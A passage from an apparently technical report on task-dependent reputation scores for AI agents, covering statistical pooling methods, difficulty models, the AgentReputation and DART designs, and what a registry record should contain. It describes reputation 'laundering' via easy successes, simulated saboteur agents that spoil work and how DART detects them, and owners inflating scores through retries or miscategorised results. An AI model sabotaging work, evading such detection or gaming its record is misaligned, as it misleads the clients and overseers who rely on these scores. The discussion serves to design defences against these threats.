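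Both gains are probably too high, because Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app from the same results they used to measure the gain. With about 24 tasks per app, a success rate has a standard error of up to ten percentage points, so some of the chosen agents may just have been lucky. The agents also use old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Still, the results suggest that choosing one agent by a single score can work almost as well as choosing an agent for each app, even when different agents are best at different things.

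Finally, a single score can be the better choice when records are short. Suppose an agent has m results for each of two types of task, and its success rates on them differ by g. The combined average is off by g/2 for each type, but it has only half the variance of an estimate from one type alone. Its average squared error is smaller as long as

m < 2p(1 − p) / g².

When success rates are about 80% and differ by ten points between types, the combined average is more accurate than a separate average for each type up to 32 results per type. For agent A, whose rates differ by 40 points, this is true only up to about two results per type.

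The limit is higher for ranking two agents that have done the same mix of work, because any difficulty they share cancels out. It depends on how much one agent's lead over the other changes between the two types. If the lead changes by ten points, the combined scores estimate it on each type more accurately than separate scores do, up to 64 results per type, even if one type is far harder for both agents.

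## Reputation scores that depend on the task and setup

A reputation system can give each agent a separate score for each kind of task or setup. Such a conditional reputation can show that an agent is good at coding and poor at web tasks, but each score is based on less evidence than a single overall score would be. The main methods differ in how they compensate for having less evidence per score.

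### A separate score for each kind of task

The simplest method applies the beta rule to each kind of task separately. The registry records the type of every task along with its outcome, and counts successes and failures for each type. Agent A, in the earlier example, succeeded at 760 of 800 coding tasks and 110 of 200 web tasks, so its scores are 761/802, or 0.95, for coding and 111/202, or 0.55, for the web. A client whose work is 20% coding and 80% web can weight the two:

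0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.63.

That matches what this client would get, whereas the single score was 0.87. The registry doesn't need data on the client's mix, because clients can apply their own weights.

Separate scores for each task and setup require more data. When an agent succeeds about 80% of the time, estimating its success rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64 results (0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). Ten types of task therefore need 640 results. If the scores also distinguish three scaffolds and four sets of tools, there are 120 combinations, which need 7,680 results. Few agents will have a record that long, and the agent's owner may replace the model before the record is complete.

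Separate scores also ignore relevant evidence from other kinds of task. An agent that has done 400 coding tasks and no web tasks gets a web score of one half, the same as an agent nobody has ever used. Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, so a good coding record should raise that estimate somewhat.

### Borrowing from the agent's other work

Partial pooling is a compromise between separate scores and a single score. It pulls each type's success rate towards the agent's overall average, and pulls hardest where there are few results. *PEBS* (2026), which uses the method to adjust for differences between individual raters, gives the standard formula:

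estimate = ω × (rate for this type) + (1 − ω) × (overall rate), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the agent's true success rates across types, and V is the variance that chance adds to the observed rate for this type. With few results, V is large, so ω is small and the estimate stays close to the overall rate.

Suppose an agent has succeeded at 322 of 400 coding tasks and 2 of 5 web tasks. Its overall rate is 324/405, or 80%, and its web rate is 40%. Suppose too that success rates typically vary by 15 points between types, so τ² is 0.0225. The average of p(1 − p) over types is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.0225 = 0.1375, and V is 0.1375/5 = 0.0275. This gives

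ω = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0275) = 0.45,

and the web estimate is 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 80% = 62%. The table shows how the estimate changes if the agent goes on succeeding at 40% of its web tasks.

| Web record | Single score | Separate web score | Partially pooled web score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 32 of 80 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

With five web tasks, the pooled estimate has a typical error of 11 points, compared with 17 for the web rate alone and 15 for the overall rate alone. Partial pooling here adds about six imaginary tasks that succeed at the agent's own average rate. The beta rule also adds imaginary tasks, but always one success and one failure.

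The method needs a value for τ, which can't be estimated from one agent with two types of task. With a τ of 5 points the web estimate would be 77%, and with 30 points it would be 45%. A registry would have to estimate τ from many agents that have done several kinds of work. A case study for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, shows how to do this for repeated pass-or-fail trials, using either a beta distribution of success rates or a normal distribution of log-odds.

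The agent's own average is also a poor target if web tasks are harder for all agents. If other agents score 20 points lower on web tasks than overall, a better target is 60%, and the estimate falls to about 53%. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024) made this kind of correction in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* when estimating a model's accuracy on topics with few questions. They predicted the accuracy from other topics, then combined that prediction with the direct average. The combined estimate had a lower squared error than either one alone, though they tested it on question answering, not agents.

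Task-dependent reputation scores are older than language-model agents. In 2012, Teacy, Luck and colleagues proposed HABIT, a Bayesian trust model with two levels, in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*. The lower level describes how each agent behaves towards each partner, and the upper level learns from many agents how these behaviours are related. In one of their examples, a user knows how well a search engine finds text and wants to know how well it finds images. HABIT uses the text results to predict the image results only if engines that are good at one are usually good at the other. To learn this pattern, it needs enough agents with records in both tasks. In experiments, HABIT was up to twice as accurate as an earlier model, BLADE, at predicting how much a partner would gain from dealing with an agent. Teacy and colleagues also tested it on data from real web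 servers.

### Predicting success from difficulty

Task type is a crude guide to difficulty, because a web task can be trivial or nearly impossible. Ge and colleagues' formula is more precise. It adds the abilities of the model and the scaffold, then subtracts the task's difficulty. To use it, a registry has to record which model and scaffold attempted which task. An agent with a combined ability of 1 has an 88% chance of success on a task of difficulty −1 and a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 1. Taking on hard jobs no longer makes an agent look worse, because the formula predicts more failures on them.

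A new task has no record of past attempts, so someone has to estimate its difficulty. Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of coding tasks from a language model's ratings of features such as how easy the result is to check, together with a numerical summary of each task's text. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, their predictions ranked a random success above a random failure 84% of the time, compared with 72% for predictions based only on each agent's average success rate.

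The main version of the difficulty estimate also uses the official solution and the tests, which a client with an unsolved problem doesn't have, but the solution adds little. In a comparison of the language model's ratings, leaving out the solution lowered the figure from 84.5% to 83.3%, and using only the problem statement lowered it to 78.6%. Predictions for a new benchmark were much weaker, at 70% and 74% on two benchmarks, compared with the 91% that known difficulties would have given. Estimated difficulty is therefore a rough guide when a client's work is unlike anything in the record.

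The method can reduce the testing needed for new combinations of known models and scaffolds. For 30 model–scaffold pairs that Ge and colleagues held out, the sum of the model's and scaffold's abilities was off by an average of 0.79 log-odds before the pair had attempted any tasks. Without that initial estimate, it took about ten randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy, and after about 40 tasks the initial estimate made little difference. *HSPR* (2026) similarly uses earlier agents' results to estimate an agent's score on a whole coding benchmark from 5% to 20% of the tasks. However, Ge and colleagues' formula doesn't help when the model or the scaffold has no earlier results.

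The formula also adds up each agent's abilities into one number, so it treats whichever agent is better on one task as better on all of them, however well difficulty is estimated. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which fits one ability per agent configuration, points out that this number can absorb the effects of the scaffold, the tools and chance. The formula corrects a single score for the difficulty of past work, but to represent two agents that are each better at different things, it needs an extra term for each combination of agent and task type. A registry could use partial pooling to keep each term near zero until the evidence supports a larger effect.

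### When scores per skill help

Xia and Wang ask when separate scores for each skill are worth having. They define conditional trust, R(i | k), as the trust to place in agent i for a task that requires skill k. Its ideal value is the agent's true ability at that skill. They consider only tasks whose results a program can check, so the evidence is objective, though scarce.

Their estimate is a weighted average of the agent's results on all skills. Results on the skill itself have a weight of 1, and results on a related skill have a weight of β, which is between 0 and 1. With two skills, n₁ and n₂ results, and average scores o₁ and o₂, the estimate for the first skill is

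(n₁o₁ + β n₂o₂) / (n₁ + β n₂).

Setting β to 0 gives separate scores for each skill, while setting it to 1 for every pair of skills gives a single score. An adaptive version multiplies β by the correlation between the two skills across agents, or uses 0 if the correlation is negative.

They tested these versions on 12 simulated agents with four skills in two related groups, running 500 trials for each set of conditions. They measured regret, the average shortfall in true ability compared with always choosing the best agent for the skill. Borrowing helped most when agents differed greatly, results were few and skills were correlated. When two agents' scores on a skill typically differed by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each agent had one result per skill, borrowing cut regret to 0.107, from 0.176 with separate scores. With many results per skill, separate scores worked as well as borrowing.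 With similar agents, a single score was enough. When the skills were unrelated, fixed borrowing made the choices slightly worse, but the adaptive version didn't.

A β of about 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit in the simulation, but it is risky when records are very uneven. For the agent with 400 coding tasks and five web tasks, a β of 0.1 makes the coding record count as 40 tasks, so the web estimate is 34.2/45, or 76%. With 4,000 coding tasks, the estimate would be 80%. Partial pooling counts the rest of the record as about six tasks, however long it is, and gives an estimate of 62%.

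Xia and Wang's real agents were far from the conditions where borrowing helps most. The 14 agents on AppWorld typically differed by 0.22 and had 24 results per app, and the correlation between apps was 0.79. Choosing the best agent for each app raised the success rate by about five points, as reported earlier, and the graded score from 0.743 to 0.784. This comparison didn't use the borrowing formula, so only the simulation provides evidence that borrowing improves honest choices.

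To see how much of this gain could be luck, suppose three agents were equally good at everything and succeeded half the time. With 24 tasks per app, picking the agent that scored best on each app would seem to add about five points over picking the one that scored best overall. This estimate assumes that the agents' results are independent, but they attempted the same tasks, so the true figure is probably lower. It is still a large part of the measured gain.

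The same problem affects another result. When Xia and Wang split the tasks into three levels of difficulty, the gain in graded score rose to between 0.059 and 0.089 and the correlation between apps fell. They conclude that mixing easy and hard tasks had hidden some specialisation. But each level had only 9 to 12 results per app, and the extra noise from such small samples would also raise the apparent gain and lower the correlation. Choosing the agents on half of the tasks and measuring the gain on the other half would distinguish between the two explanations.

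Small gains are to be expected when agents solve mostly the same tasks, as the leading coding agents do. Conditional scores can still be useful when they don't change which agent is best. A client who knows that the best available agent succeeds at 95% of coding tasks and 55% of web tasks can check the web work more carefully, pay less for it or give it to a person.

### Carrying a good name from one skill to another

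Any method that uses an agent's record in one skill to rate it in another is open to what Xia and Wang call laundering. The agent's owner collects successes on easy work that the system treats as related to a more valuable skill, and the system then sends the agent jobs it can't do. Checking the records for false entries doesn't help, because the successes are real.

In Xia and Wang's formula, an agent with no results on the target skill has n₁ = 0. The estimate becomes βn₂o₂/(βn₂) = o₂. Both β and the amount of evidence cancel out, so one success on easy work counts as much as a thousand. They added such an agent to the AppWorld data, with a perfect record on note-taking and no ability at phone tasks. The system sent it the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The adaptive version was no safer, because honest agents' scores on the two skills were correlated.

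One of the four defences tested prevented the loss, bringing regret back to 0. It borrows no evidence from other skills until an agent has attempted the target skill. An agent can still get around this by attempting the target skill a few times and failing, but those failures count against it, and outweighing them takes many more successes on other skills. The rule also denies honest agents credit for their other work when they have no record on the target skill.

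Partial pooling towards an agent's own average has the same weakness, because an agent with a perfect record elsewhere would start a new skill at 100%. It might be safer to start from the average of all agents on the target skill and limit how far the agent's other work can shift that estimate. Similarly, HABIT suggests starting newcomers with the level of trust that earlier newcomers turned out to deserve. If many earlier newcomers were bad agents under new names, later ones start with less trust, which reduces the incentive to change names.

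### Two designs for agent markets

*AgentReputation* warns against mixing contexts and proposes a "reputation card" for each type of work. Each card records an agent's success rates, how recent they are and how rigorously the work was checked. A security audit reviewed by an expert counts for more than one checked only by an automatic scanner. Separate rules based on the cards determine which agent gets a job, what data it may see and how carefully its work is checked. Agents also put down a deposit, which they can lose.

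In the paper's example, one agent has attempted 500 debugging tasks with 92% success and ten security tasks that a scanner checked. Another has attempted only 50 debugging tasks, but experts have reviewed its 30 security tasks, and 85% of those succeeded. For an important security audit, the framework excludes the debugging records and favours the second agent.

That seems the right choice, but ignoring debugging altogether goes too far if coding skills are correlated. It also leaves new agents without a track record, so the paper suggests small test jobs or larger deposits for them. The paper reports no experiments, so the whole framework, including the weights for different checks, is still a proposal.

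Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, built a system and tested parts of it. DART gives each agent one overall reputation and a list of ten capabilities. It scores an agent for a job by combining how well the agent's capabilities match the requirements, that match multiplied by the agent's reputation, and a deduction if the agent is already busy. After each task, the published procedure updates the reputation but not the capabilities. A failed database query would therefore lower the agent's standing for every kind of job without changing its database rating.

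Kumal and colleagues simulated 19 agents on 150 tasks from AgentBench, a collection of agent benchmarks, running the simulation five times for each version of the system. Matching agents to tasks by capability alone gave a success rate of 89.07%. Adding reputation raised it to 90.40%, and the full system, which also balances workloads, adjusts rewards and looks for suspicious behaviour, reached 93.33%. The gain from reputation alone is about the size of its standard error, so it could be chance, while the gain from the full system is about three times its standard error.

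Reputation may have added so little because of how DART assigns jobs. DART picks an agent at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the agent's combined score. These scores can differ by at most 1, so the highest-scoring agent is at most about 2.7 times as likely to get a job as the lowest-scoring one.

DART also removed three simulated saboteurs, which spoiled 60%, 70% and 100% of their work, without removing any honest agent. It detected them by averaging signs of bad work over each agent's last five tasks, a separate check from the reputation score. Kumal and colleagues didn't test saboteurs that adjust their behaviour to avoid detection, and they ran the blockchain part only on a local test network.

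### Who decides what counts as the same kind of task

Every conditional score depends on how the registry sorts tasks. Xia and Wang sorted tasks by main app, which ignored any other apps a task needed. Sorting by difficulty, number of steps or tools might have changed which agents scored best. *AgentReputation* lists the lack of a standard way to describe tasks and checks as an open problem.

Broad categories hide differences between agents, while narrow ones contain too few results to score agents reliably. Owners also have a financial interest in how results are categorized. An owner would like an agent's failures filed under a category that clients rarely look at and its easy successes under a valuable one. Having the client label the job before the agent starts would make this harder, unless the owner also controls the client.

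*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a score from partial results can be close to the final score even when the results leave out a group of tasks that would reverse a comparison. A registry should therefore show how many results it has in each category, and sometimes give no ranking. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) can likewise withhold a ranking on a benchmark. It compares two agents while an evaluation is running, and either reaches a decision, requests more results or abstains when the budget runs out. When the only question was which agent was better, it reached the same conclusions as the full evaluation on three benchmarks, using 15% to 25% of the results.

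### What a record needs to contain

A registry can change its formula or categories later only if it has kept the individual results, because it can't divide up totals of successes and failures.

Evaluators largely agree that an agent is identified by its setup as well as its model. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats benchmark entries as separate agents if they differ in model, scaffold, tools or execution limits. *ParEvalLayer* adds the prompts, the retry rules and the program that checks the result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka conclude that an evaluation should name both the model and the scaffold, because neither alone predicted the score or the cost. The table lists the fields that follow from these sources and from the effects measured in earlier sections.

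| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning setting | A new model inherits the old one's record |
| Scaffold version, standing instructions and limits | A change of setup looks like inconsistency |
| Tools, with their names and descriptions | Nobody can tell whether a failure came from a changed tool |
| Task type and a description of the task | Nobody can adjust for the mix or difficulty of past work |
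| Number of attempts, with the result of each | Retries look like skill |
| How someone checked the result | Weak checks count as much as strict ones |
| Date and an identifier for the client's setup | Many results from one client look like broad evidence |

The number of attempts can greatly affect an agent's reported success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 97% of the time. If its owner reported only whether it eventually finished the job, its reported success rate would be almost twice the true rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses several attempts at each task because only repeated attempts show how much of the variation is chance.

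Scaffolds change so often that a registry that treated each version as a new agent would never accumulate a record. Partial pooling can help here too, by starting each version's estimate at the previous version's success rate. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, if successive versions typically differ by three percentage points, a long record of the old version counts as much as about 177 tasks with the new one. If they differ by 15 points, it counts as much as about six. Estimating the typical difference requires a registry that has stored the version numbers.

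A detailed record can still be false. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each agent signs its prompts, responses, tool calls and results with a private key. The signature proves which agent submitted a record but, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. To verify the contents, the registry needs a check that the agent's owner doesn't control. Clients may also refuse to publish their prompts or code. A registry could instead store a hash of this material, which would show whether the setup had changed without revealing its contents, but then nobody could estimate a task's difficulty from its description.
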